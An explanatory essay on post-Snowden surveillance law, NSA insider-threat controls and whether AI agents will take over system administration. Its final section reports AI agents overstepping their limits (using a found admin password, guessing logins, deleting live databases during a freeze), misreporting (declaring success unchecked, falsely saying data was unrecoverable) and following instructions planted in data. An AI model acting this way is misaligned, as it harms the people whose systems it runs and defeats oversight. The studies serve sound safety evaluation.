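President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil, whose communications the NSA had reportedly intercepted, postponed a state visit to Washington in September 2013. A week later she told the United Nations General Assembly that the surveillance breached international law. Brazil and Germany then sponsored a resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the assembly adopted that December without a vote. The resolution was not binding, and American and British diplomats had helped soften its wording on surveillance abroad.

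In April 2014 Rousseff signed the Marco Civil, a law on internet users' rights that Brazil's Congress had been considering since 2011. Her government had tried to add a power to make foreign companies store Brazilians' data in Brazil, but dropped it to get the bill passed. Storing the data there would have put it under Brazilian law, but American companies holding it would still have had to obey American orders. The final law protects the secrecy of communications, but also makes internet providers keep records for a year of when users connect.

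Chancellor Angela Merkel responded to the news about her phone by saying that spying among friends was unacceptable. In March 2014 the German parliament opened an inquiry, which soon turned to Germany's own foreign intelligence service, the BND. The inquiry's members learned that from 2004 to 2008 the BND had tapped cables in Frankfurt and passed some of the traffic to the NSA, in an operation called Eikonal. The BND tried to filter out Germans' messages but could not do so reliably.

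The BND had also searched traffic at a listening station in Bavaria for addresses and numbers supplied by the NSA. In 2015 a former judge appointed to examine the NSA's lists found that nearly 40,000 entries broke the two agencies' agreement, many of them belonging to European governments and companies. The BND had been spying on friendly governments for its own purposes as well. Merkel testified in February 2017 that she had not known about this spying. Federal prosecutors had already closed their investigation into the tapping of her phone because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court.

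In 2016, before the inquiry issued its final report, parliament passed a law that expressly allowed the BND to collect foreigners' communications from cables in Germany. Journalists and press-freedom groups challenged the law, and in May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional because German basic rights also protect foreigners abroad from German surveillance. The court allowed bulk collection to continue under stricter rules and independent review, which parliament enacted in 2021. The ruling gives foreigners much stronger constitutional protection than American law does.

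### Britain

The British government did not condemn the surveillance, because its own agency, GCHQ, was the NSA's closest partner. Much of its legal trouble came from keeping the rules secret. In February 2015 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, ruled that GCHQ's use of data obtained by the NSA had been unlawful until late 2014 because the public had not known what safeguards applied. The government had disclosed some of these safeguards during the case, and the tribunal accepted that this made the arrangement lawful from then on.

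In November 2015 the home secretary, Theresa May, admitted to Parliament that the security service MI5 had been collecting telephone metadata in bulk for ten years under a vague provision of a 1984 telecommunications law. She was introducing a bill to set out such powers more clearly in law.

The bill became the Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016. It authorized bulk interception, bulk hacking and the collection of metadata, and let ministers order internet companies to keep, for up to a year, records of the services each customer connected to. It also required a judge to approve most of the warrants a minister signed. Ministers had previously approved interception without a judge.

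On May 25, 2021, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the European Union, ruled against Britain's older interception system in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The court held that bulk interception does not in itself violate human rights, but that a country must have safeguards at every stage. Under the old British system, warrants lacked independent approval, and the applications for them did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use.

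The 2016 act also lets ministers secretly order a company to keep the ability to hand over data. In early 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had used this power to demand access to encrypted backups that Apple could not read. Apple stopped offering that protection to new British users that February.

### The European data-transfer cases

European Union law generally allows companies to send personal data to another country only if that country protects it adequately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can declare that a country meets this standard. In 2000 it declared that American companies met the standard if they joined Safe Harbour, a voluntary set of privacy principles.

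After Snowden's disclosures, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who had used Facebook since 2008, complained to Ireland's data protection authority. He argued that American law did not protect the data Facebook moved from Ireland to its servers in the United States. The authority rejected his complaint because of the Commission's Safe Harbour decision, and the case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which declared Safe Harbour invalid on October 6, 2015. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission’s US Safe Harbour Decision* (2015), one of the main reasons was that the Safe Harbour principles bound companies but not the American government, and companies had to ignore them whenever they conflicted with national security demands. Another was that Europeans had no legal means to see or correct the data that American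 agencies held about them.

The judges held that another country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a standard that later cases have followed. They relied on two papers the Commission had published in November 2013 for the facts about American access, and did not investigate how PRISM worked.

The Commission and the American government replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield in 2016, adding an ombudsperson in the State Department to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck this down too on July 16, 2020. *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020) explains that American surveillance law did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. More than 5,000 American companies were relying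 on Privacy Shield, according to the ACLU's *Top European Court Invalidates U.S.–E.U. Data-Transfer Agreement* (2020).

The court still allowed companies to transfer data under standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data. But a contract cannot bind the NSA, so the sender had to check whether the recipient could keep its promises under American law, and stop sending data if it could not. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to send data under these clauses.

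*Executive Order 14086* (Biden, 2022) limited US signals intelligence to what was necessary for, and proportionate to, a list of approved purposes. Under the order, a European can complain through a national regulator to a civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, then ask a new Data Protection Review Court to review the decision. The person never learns whether the agencies collected anything. On this basis, the European Commission approved a third agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on July 10, 2023.

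Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the EU's decision that the United States adequately protects personal data. He lost on September 3, 2025. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025) summarizes the ruling. The General Court accepted that the U.S. Data Protection Review Court was independent, even though an executive order created it and the attorney general appoints its members. It reasoned that the United States needed only equivalent safeguards, not identical institutions. It also held that agencies did not need a judge's permission before collecting data in bulk if a court could review the collection afterward.

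According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Protection des données* (2025), the General Court examined American law as it stood when the Commission made its decision in July 2023. Part of its reasoning depended on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the attorney general consults when appointing the review court's members. Trump's dismissals had since left the board without a quorum. We can therefore learn little from the judgment about whether the safeguards still work. Later in the month of the judgment, the board announced in a press release, PCLOB (2025), that the intelligence agencies had updated their procedures as the order required. That is useful evidence, but mainly about written policies and training.

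Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's members do not make them independent.
- A tribunal must be established by law, and an executive order is not enough.
- Bulk collection requires permission from an independent body beforehand. Here he relies partly on the Strasbourg judgment against Britain.
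- The president can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies may collect in bulk.

The US Supreme Court then raised a separate problem on June 29, 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The FTC enforces the promises companies make when they join the framework, and the EU's treaties require independent oversight of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published the same day, Schrems's campaign group, noyb, called for the Commission to withdraw its approval. A month later, Talus (2026), the chair of the EU's board of data protection regulators, asked the Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* to assess whether the ruling affected the framework.

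Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that American and European officials played this down at a conference in November. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The law professors Propp and Swire likewise argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* that the ruling leaves the complaints system for surveillance intact. They are probably right about the ruling's direct effect. But that system had a more basic weakness from the start, since any president can revoke the executive order behind it, as noyb pointed out.

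The framework was still valid on December 1, 2026, according to Advokatfirman Delphi's *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026), and more than 3,700 organizations had joined it. In mid-November, the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on Latombe's appeal, and Schrems was preparing his third challenge.

### Did governments legalize what they had condemned?

Critics in the United States often say that European governments objected to American surveillance and then gave themselves the same powers. France is the clearest example. It summoned the American ambassador in October 2013 over reports that the NSA was collecting French telephone records, although *Le Monde* had revealed in July that France's own foreign intelligence service was storing metadata in bulk. In 2015 the French parliament passed two laws that authorized bulk surveillance, one of them for international communications. Germany did the same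 with a 2016 law.

The charge against those governments is fair, but it leaves out some important differences. Britain had never objected. Merkel and Rousseff complained most about spying on allied leaders, and a government can object to that while still wanting its own agencies to search foreign traffic for terrorists. The new laws also replaced secret practices with published rules, as many critics of the NSA had asked, although a published power can still be disproportionate.

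The charge is weaker against the courts. The Court of Justice struck down the EU's own law on retaining telephone and internet metadata in April 2014, 18 months before it ruled against Safe Harbour, and it has since limited national versions as well. But EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the court mostly cannot review agencies that tap cables without ordering companies to help. American officials can reasonably complain that the court examines the NSA's work more fully than it can examine the BND's.

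Governments have tried persistently to keep such powers. Belgium's first two laws on keeping metadata fell after Court of Justice rulings in 2014 and 2020, according to *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026), and it adopted a third in 2022. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court whose opinions do not bind it, concluded that EU law forbids several parts of the third law. He would still let countries keep everyone's metadata if companies stored each type separately and nobody could combine them, according to *Retention of electronic communications data* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital-rights groups, fear that this would open the way to mass retention across the EU. If the judges agree with Szpunar, European governments will have more freedom to store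 their own residents' data in bulk.

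## Did the NSA automate away its system administrators?

The NSA had to fix the weaknesses in its own networks that Snowden had used. In August 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, said the agency was cutting about 90 percent of its system administrators and automating much of their work. The NSA did change how administrators worked, but auditors found three years later that the number of people with privileged access had been rising.

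### The rules made after Manning

President Obama had already tried to prevent another leak like Manning's. On October 7, 2011, he signed an order to protect classified networks (Route Fifty, *Obama issues 'WikiLeaks Order' to protect classified nets*, 2011). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 13587* (2011), required every agency with a classified network to start a program against insider threats, meaning people who misuse the access their employer has given them. Agencies also had to assess themselves each year. The rules covered contractors, and officials could not use them to deter lawful whistleblowing.

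The order made the secretary of defense and the NSA's director jointly responsible for technical standards on classified networks across the government, and for checking whether agencies met them. Alexander therefore helped oversee other agencies' defenses while his own agency's had serious gaps.

The order took effect too slowly to stop Snowden. A task force had a year to write minimum standards for the new programs, and Obama issued them in November 2012, four months after Snowden began downloading in bulk. One planned measure was software to monitor intelligence networks for unusual behavior. The NSA had not installed the latest version in Hawaii before Snowden started at Booz Allen, according to Dawn's *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), a Reuters report. An official said this was mainly because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it properly.

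The software might not have caught Snowden anyway. The NSA's existing alerts had not flagged his large transfers because his job included moving files, and a program that looks for unusual behavior has the same difficulty with an administrator. It would have had a better chance of detecting his searches of colleagues' personal drives.

The most direct fix after Manning was to stop people from writing files to discs. Defense officials told a Senate committee in March 2011 that they had disabled this ability on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet computers. Snowden worked on different networks, and his plan still depended on copying files to removable media.

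### The 90 percent plan

Alexander described the cut on August 8, 2013, at a cybersecurity conference in New York. Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013), which reproduces a Reuters report, puts the number of administrators at about 1,000. Alexander said the NSA had been using people to transfer data, secure networks and do "things that machines are probably better at doing". He said automation would make the networks faster and easier to defend, and would leave fewer people with access to secrets.

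The agency said this work had begun before the leak and that Snowden's disclosures had sped it up. Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013) noted that the NSA had not immediately said whether the administrators would lose their jobs or move to other duties. The difference matters because a reassigned administrator who keeps the same rights still has privileged access.

Alexander gave little technical detail, and Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* reported only that the new system would resemble a "thin virtual cloud structure". In a private cloud, a pool of servers runs many virtual computers, which staff can reach through thin clients like those the Hawaii site was adopting. Administrators prepare one standard virtual computer, and software then copies it, updates the copies, moves data when a server fills up and restarts machines that fail. Technicians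 no longer have to log on to each machine, so fewer of them need accounts that can open the files stored there.

Much of Snowden's work for Dell, such as moving files between servers and installing patches, fits that description. The NSA had also built a database system called Accumulo, which labels each item of data and shows users only the items their accounts are authorized to access. Software like this can enforce part of the need-to-know rule that Manning and Snowden had been trusted to apply to themselves.

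Four days after the speech, the security specialist Bruce Schneier doubted in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013) that anyone could automate 90 percent of an administrator's job, or that doing so would improve security. He argued that computers need trusted people to run them, and that an agency with so much computing power would need thousands of these people, some of whom would become whistleblowers.

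Some of his readers disagreed about how much software could do. One cited a project in which engineers described a network of 42 workstations and 7 routers in less than three pages. Software turned that description into about 200 pages of settings that technicians would otherwise have had to write and maintain. Another pointed out that good tools let one person manage hundreds or even thousands of servers.

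Two weeks later, Schneier took a more favorable view of the plan in *Protecting Against Leakers*. He called limiting the number of trusted people the best defense and said Alexander was attempting this, though too late. Schneier was right that some trusted people have to remain, but his estimate of thousands looks too high for a network with modern tools. The 90 percent figure also leaves out how automation affects the administrators who remain. Whoever controls the software that updates every machine can alter every machine, so each of them may be more powerful than the ones who left.

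### What the 2016 audit found

The NSA began a broader set of repairs, called Secure the Net, in June 2013. It eventually included 40 measures, and the director wanted all of them finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress asked for an independent check, which led to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016).

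The auditors chose seven privileged-access measures they considered especially important. Between January and July 2016, they visited NSA headquarters, its Texas center, the Utah Data Center and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not visit Hawaii, and the four sites were not a random sample, so the results cannot give a failure rate for the whole agency. *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says* (Savage, 2017) reported that the government released a censored copy of their report after *The New York Times* sued for it.

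| Measure | Result | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new model for system administration | Effective | Several levels of access, matched to people's tasks |
| Count the administrators | Effective | A count, and removal of some unneeded rights |
| Require two people to enter data centers and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk administrators not covered |
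| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | A steady rise after the first cut |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not effective | A steady rise from March 2014 to March 2015 |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective | Software did not cover all of them |

Before Snowden's disclosures, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. In June 2013 it gave the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a figure from a hand-kept spreadsheet. It could not show the auditors this spreadsheet because it no longer had it. Over the next three months it removed privileged access from a group of users and required them to reapply by email with a justification. Other privileged users did not have to do this.

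This produced a better list of who had privileged access. But the Department of Defense Inspector General objected that the NSA had treated the new list as proof of a reduction instead of as the starting point for one. The number of people with privileged access then rose consistently until May 2016. The totals are redacted, so the public cannot tell whether the increase was large.

Much the same happened with data transfer agents, who are allowed to move data in or out of a system on removable media. Their rights most resembled those Snowden had needed to get files out of the building. The NSA's list of these agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the agency made them all reapply, received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the previous total number of agents, and declared the measure complete. It then approved more and more agents over the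 following year.

The auditors blamed the lack of an overall plan. Officials had chosen measures in working groups without recording how they would judge each one's success, and in some cases documented the work only after reporting it complete. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had prioritized action over assessing particular risks. The agency did not finish a risk assessment until April 2016.

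The NSA asked the auditors to describe its approach as urgent and "tactical" instead, but they kept their wording. Its chief information officer, Gregory Smithberger, called the progress "a good news story" and argued that no single measure could remove the risk from a network whose needs changed daily. He had a point about urgency, because the agency could not safely wait for a perfect plan in June 2013. But urgency is a much weaker excuse for 2015, when the agency was telling Congress that most of the work was done.

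The audit did not directly test Alexander's promise. Privileged users are a wider group than system administrators, so the NSA could have cut one while the other grew. But removing about 900 administrators would have given it strong evidence of a reduction to show the auditors, who repeatedly asked for such evidence. Neither the public text of the audit nor the House Intelligence Committee's review gives the number of administrators who remained. The NSA most likely reorganized and partly automated administrators' work without coming close to a 90 percent cut in the people who held such access.

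The repairs went on for years. Congress told the NSA to plan to finish its network improvements by the end of 2018, including on systems it used outside its own buildings. In July 2018 the agency's inspector general still found removable media that nobody had scanned for viruses and data centers without the planned two-person controls, according to a news story copied to the Interesting People mailing list.

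People were still essential in November 2026, when an outage of NSANet closed the agency's Maryland headquarters. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reported that the NSA blamed scheduled maintenance and that specialists were working to fix the problem. The outage doesn't show how many administrators the agency employs, but it supports Schneier's basic point, because somebody still has to repair the damage if software installs a faulty update on every machine.

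### What each control would have stopped

Two-person control prevents anyone from completing a sensitive task alone. Requiring two people to enter a machine room would have done little to stop Snowden, who gathered files over the network. A similar rule for removable media would have forced him to involve someone else whenever he copied files to a drive. He might have succeeded, since one colleague had believed his story about patches and at least one other had helped him reach files he could not open himself, but he would have had to take that risk repeatedly.

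Schneier warned that two-person control can double personnel costs, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to remove most of the staff. If the NSA had kept 100 administrators and paired them, it would have had 50 teams. One member of each pair must also understand each command as the other types it. In an anonymous account, one of Schneier's readers said he had studied the method for a client and concluded that each worker needed two or three highly skilled watchers. He said a worker at the client later installed a secret way into a system in front of the person watching.

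Two-stage authentication requires two proofs of identity, such as a password and a physical token. It would have made a stolen password useless by itself, and might have stopped Snowden from using a co-worker's account after the co-worker walked away. It would not have affected what he could open with his own account, including the internal pages he collected with wget. The House Intelligence Committee considered two-stage authentication one of the simpler fixes, but the NSA had not finished it for administrators by July 2014.

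Tiering gives administrators only the rights their tasks require. A technician who installs patches does not need the right to search everyone's personal drive. Strict tiers could have blocked those searches, but they would not have kept Snowden from pages open to ordinary users or from the documents he could read as an analyst at Booz Allen. Tiers also slow repairs, because a technician who finds a fault may have to wait for someone with higher rights. The committee directed the NSA to add a two-person rule for administrators in the highest tier, Tier 3, and for some in Tier 2.

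Monitoring offered the most chances to catch Snowden, because he copied files for about ten months. The committee singled out automatic detection of misused downloading tools as a fairly simple change. It concluded that this, together with disabling removable media for people who did not need it and requiring two people for each transfer, would have greatly reduced what he took or stopped him altogether. That judgment is convincing because the three changes address both steps of his method, collecting the files and carrying them out. Monitoring still requires network capacity and staff who can tell theft from heavy but legitimate use.

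### Four later cases

Federal agents arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who, like Snowden, had worked for Booz Allen, on August 27, 2016, two days before the date on the audit. Over about two decades he had taken home secret papers and a huge number of digital files, which agents found in his house, shed and car. The government did not show that he had passed any of it on. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information and was sentenced to nine years in prison.

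Martin's thefts began long before Secure the Net, so they are not a fair test of it as a whole. But three years of new controls did not expose him. Politico reported that the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab alerted the NSA after someone it linked to Martin sent its researchers strange messages. Controls on computers also cannot find paper documents kept in a car.

Joshua Schulte was a software engineer at the CIA with administrator rights on a system that held the agency's hacking tools. After he quarreled with a colleague, managers took away some of those rights but left him a working login to the underlying server. Prosecutors showed that on April 20, 2016, he used that login to restore the system to an earlier state in which he was still an administrator, then copied its backup files and deleted records of what he had done. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017.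 In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years for the leak and other crimes, including possessing child sexual abuse images.

The post-Snowden controls should have prevented Schulte's theft. In 2017 a CIA task force found that users of the system he copied from had shared administrator passwords and that the system had no effective controls on removable media. The task force also admitted that the CIA might never have noticed the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the files. The House committee noted in its review, finished five months after Schulte copied the files, that the CIA had still not introduced multi-factor authentication (which includes two-stage authentication) on its main systems. Secure the Net was an NSA program, and other agencies had not learned the same lesson quickly enough.

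Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain computer networks at a base on Cape Cod. He had a Top Secret clearance and could read intelligence on JWICS that had nothing to do with his network maintenance work. From 2022 he shared secrets, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he printed and photographed documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he received 15 years in prison in November 2024.

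Controls on discs and drives could not stop someone who used a printer. The Air Force's inspector general found that nobody monitored what people printed in Teixeira's unit and that he sometimes worked at night with little supervision. More than one supervisor had seen him reading or taking notes on intelligence he did not need, but they failed to report every incident to security officials. His unit had also invited technicians to intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. A technician with less access could have done the same job, which is the strongest support any of these cases gives to Alexander's aim.

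Nathan Laatsch, a 28-year-old computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was arrested in May 2025. He worked in the agency's Insider Threat Division, one of the offices that grew out of the effort to prevent another Manning or Snowden. Prosecutors said he had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government because he disagreed with the Trump administration. They said he copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk over about three days, carried the pages out, and then left a thumb drive in a Virginia park for someone he believed was a foreign official but who was working for the FBI.

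The FBI had opened its investigation after a tip that March, before Laatsch wrote the notes. Monitoring software can record which documents an employee opens, but not what the employee copies by hand. A two-person rule for removable media would not have applied to a notepad. Laatsch's own job involved the systems that monitor other employees.

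## Will AI systems be among the first to fill these posts?

The NSA's 2013 plan relied mainly on scripts, which are instructions that a person writes in advance and a computer follows the same way every time. Companies now also sell AI agents for this work. These are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using software tools and accounts that people have given them. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a loop in which a language model proposes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next command.

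A script that deletes log files older than 90 days does only that, and an engineer can read every line before it runs. An agent told to free up disk space can investigate what is filling the disk and deal with a situation nobody planned for, but it can also delete something people need. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), some agents given this kind of instruction deleted the backup copy of a table of orders.

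### The tasks and the grades of autonomy

Administrators do several kinds of work, and agents are not equally ready for all of them:

- **Monitoring:** watching logs and alerts for faults or misuse.
- **Patching:** installing updates and reversing the ones that fail.
- **Incident repair:** finding out why a service has broken and restoring it.
- **Account management:** creating accounts and setting what each one can open.
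- **Data transfer:** moving files between servers, or between networks on removable media.

An agent can have one of three levels of autonomy on each task. It can advise, by reading logs and proposing a fix that a person then makes, act after a person approves each change, or act alone, with people checking the record afterward. An agent that advises may need only to read logs and settings, but one that acts alone needs much of an administrator's privileged access. AI could fairly count as having filled an administrator's post if agents acted alone on most of these tasks and the employer no longer needed a person in the job.

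### The case for an early handover

Administrators work almost entirely through computers, which can log each command. Many results are also easy to check, such as whether a website loads. Because the work continues around the clock, administrators may have to work evenings, nights and weekends, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. InfoQ (2026) quotes Madhu Balaji of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, who wrote that an engineer answering an alert at 2 a.m. routinely needs hours to piece together what went wrong. He was announcing a product that automates this investigation, but few administrators would dispute his description.

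Employers also have a security reason to give this work to AI systems. Keith Alexander wanted fewer people to have access to secrets, and an AI agent that did the work of ten administrators would let an agency close ten privileged accounts. But the agent would need its own account, and someone would have to control it.

### How well do agents repair broken systems?

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, tested agents on 20 repair jobs. For each job, they started a complete business application, such as an online shop, introduced a fault, and kept simulated customers using the application. The agent had an hour and limited permissions. To pass, it had to bring speed and error rates back to normal with a repair that lasted, for example through a restart, without touching anything off limits. The researchers ran 3,000 trials across ten models.

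The best result was 64.3 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at one of its higher reasoning settings. Averaged over all settings, Astra passed 59 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent, a gap too small to rank them with so few tasks. Price is clearly not the obstacle. An attempt by Astra cost $3.28 on average, about four minutes' pay for the median administrator, who earned $96,800 in 2024, or about $46.50 an hour.

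The failures are more of an obstacle. In 448 of the 1,948 failed attempts, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. Agents were also poor at judging when they had finished. In 1,638 attempts they took every action in the reference solution, but only 59 percent of those attempts passed. In about half of the others, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, often because the agent stopped while a backlog was still clearing or damaged records remained. Most of the rest broke a safety rule, sometimes because the agent changed a setting it had already corrected. This weakens the argument that the work is easy to check, because although every task had a check, the agents often did not make an equivalent one before declaring success.

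Real administrators also must handle several problems at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The agents were on duty for 90 minutes while about 60 overlapping faults appeared. They earned points for linking alerts to the right fault, finding its cause and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time.

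A fixed runbook, a set of rules with no AI, came second with 33.5 points. The winner used ordinary rules to group the alerts and a language model to diagnose the cause and plan the repair. Both did better than agents with more freedom, including two popular coding agents. This suggests that better scripts, or scripts that call a model for one step, will do some of the work people expect AI to take over.

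One type of fault in the test resembled a failed patch. Someone had released the wrong version of a program, and the remedy was to go back to the old one. In one run, the hybrid did this about three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered. In another run with the same type of fault, the coding agent Claude Code found the affected service but tried two useless changes and a third that the test's safety rules blocked. It then went back to the old version, but too late to count.

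These scores probably understate what agents can do. Tian and colleagues used two relatively cheap models rather than the strongest available, and each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes. They tested no human engineers, who might also have struggled with six faults at a time. Tian and colleagues note that leading agents diagnosed up to 72.6 percent of incidents and fixed up to 78.5 percent on SREGym, an earlier benchmark that presents one incident at a time. The gap between the benchmarks still suggests that success on single incidents doesn't reliably predict how well an agent would run a system all day.

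Fu and colleagues compared automated methods with human database administrators on DBA-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark of 106 database problems. The administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the problems, and the best automated method safely repaired 17.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have been released since, so the gap may have narrowed. But *DiagDBench* (2026), a November benchmark of 454 database test cases annotated by experts, found persistent limitations in the agents it tested.

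Command-line tests cover a wider range of work but measure administration less directly. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the standard one, Terminal-Bench 2.0, as 89 tasks on subjects including machine learning, security and system administration. *TerminalWorld* (2026) cautions that the tasks in such tests often differ from real workflows, so a high score may not show that an agent is good at routine work.

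### Vague orders, planted text and borrowed passwords

An administrator who is told to "delete the old one" and finds three candidates will usually ask which one. Ji and colleagues tested whether AI agents do the same, using 69 routine tasks such as removing an outdated branch of code or restarting a server. They varied how clearly each instruction named the action and its target. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Wording that showed that a mistake would affect a shared or live system did little to make them more cautious.

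The researchers made most of the instructions vague on purpose and turned off requests for confirmation, so these percentages are not the error rate an employer should expect. But managers often give vague instructions too, and the results are a strong reason to have a person approve each change.

Approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting the agent proceed with fewer prompts. An agent that formally needs approval can end up acting alone without its employer ever deciding that it should.

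Agents can also be manipulated through the text they read. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, and may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Kaya and colleagues asked agents to summarize customer-support notes, one of which contained an instruction to the reader. They gave the agents restricted accounts, set up largely as the database makers recommend. These accounts could not delete whole tables but could delete individual records, since many ordinary jobs require it. Some original records were still lost, and on four of the eight database systems tested this way, instructions planted in the data led to between a third and a little over half of that loss.

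The same study found behavior resembling Snowden's requests for his colleagues' logins. The researchers left an administrator's password in a table, and agents with restricted accounts used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, though one model used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. In a task designed to test this behavior, the agents never found the password, but they tried to guess an administrator's login in 127 of 288 trials. The database refused every guess. Kaya and colleagues tested only small models that an ordinary company could run itself, so stronger models may behave differently. Their results show that an agent can look for a way around a restriction just to finish its task, without any grievance or plan to steal data.

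### What cloud providers let their agents do

The largest cloud companies now sell agents for incident repair, and the permissions they recommend show how much they trust these agents. Microsoft released its Azure SRE Agent to all customers in March 2026. The agent has its own account, and Microsoft distinguishes between which systems it can reach and whether it must ask before acting.

At the default level, called Reader, the agent can view systems but not change them. If a repair requires a change, the agent asks to use a person's permissions temporarily, according to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*. The Privileged level lets it carry out approved actions itself, such as restarting a program. Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* advises customers to choose this level only once they trust the agent's behavior. The agent also has an autonomous mode, which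 Microsoft recommends for repeatable tasks. This mode relies on smaller agents that the customer has approved in advance.

Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a typical repair in review mode. The agent drafts a plan but cannot carry it out until a manager with the Administrator role approves it. The agent then makes the change. The agent does most of the administrator's work, but a person still holds the authority and can answer for the result.

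In *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*, Jain (2026) claimed that Microsoft ran more than 1,300 of these agents, which had handled over 35,000 incidents and saved more than 20,000 engineering hours a month. The announcement was advertising the product and does not explain how Microsoft counted the hours. If the figures are right, each agent saved about 15 hours a month, and together they did the work of around 120 full-time engineers, which would be useful but far from replacing the staff at one of the world's largest technology companies.

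AWS released its DevOps Agent at the end of March. It starts investigating when an alert arrives, without waiting for a person to ask. According to daily.dev, AWS cited early results of up to 75 percent shorter repair times and 94 percent accuracy in finding causes. The 75 percent figure is a best case, so the typical saving could be much smaller. daily.dev also reported that readers worried about who would be accountable when such an agent acted on live systems. In May a guide by Tech Jacks Solutions described the agent as read-only by design, able to write only support tickets. In late June AWS created a separate set of permissions for the agent called "Actions", which suggests that AWS was preparing to let it do more.

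### How quickly do employers hand over the keys?

Many employers have moved faster than the cloud companies advise. Kaya and colleagues describe three cases in which an agent deleted a live database:

- **July 2025:** An agent from the software company Replit deleted the database of an application that the founder of SaaStr, a business-software community, was building. He had declared a freeze on changes. The agent told him he could not recover the data, but he could.
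- **February 2026:** An agent moving the systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community, deleted its database and the automatic backups. AWS recovered the data a day later from a copy it held internally.
- **April 2026:** An agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was supposed to be working on a test system. It found an access token with excessive rights in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored with it. The hosting company restored the data and changed its service so that deletions no longer take effect at once.

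The agent's instructions did not stop it in any of these cases, and the data survived because another company or system held a copy the agent could not reach. The deletions are evidence that giving agents broad rights is dangerous, but also that people readily do it. Small companies had given agents access to live systems, or left a powerful token where an agent could find it, before they had reliable limits in place. After the PocketOS deletion, the hosting company made deletion slower instead of banning agents. Employers will probably react the same way, since delays and protected backups let them keep the savings from using agents.

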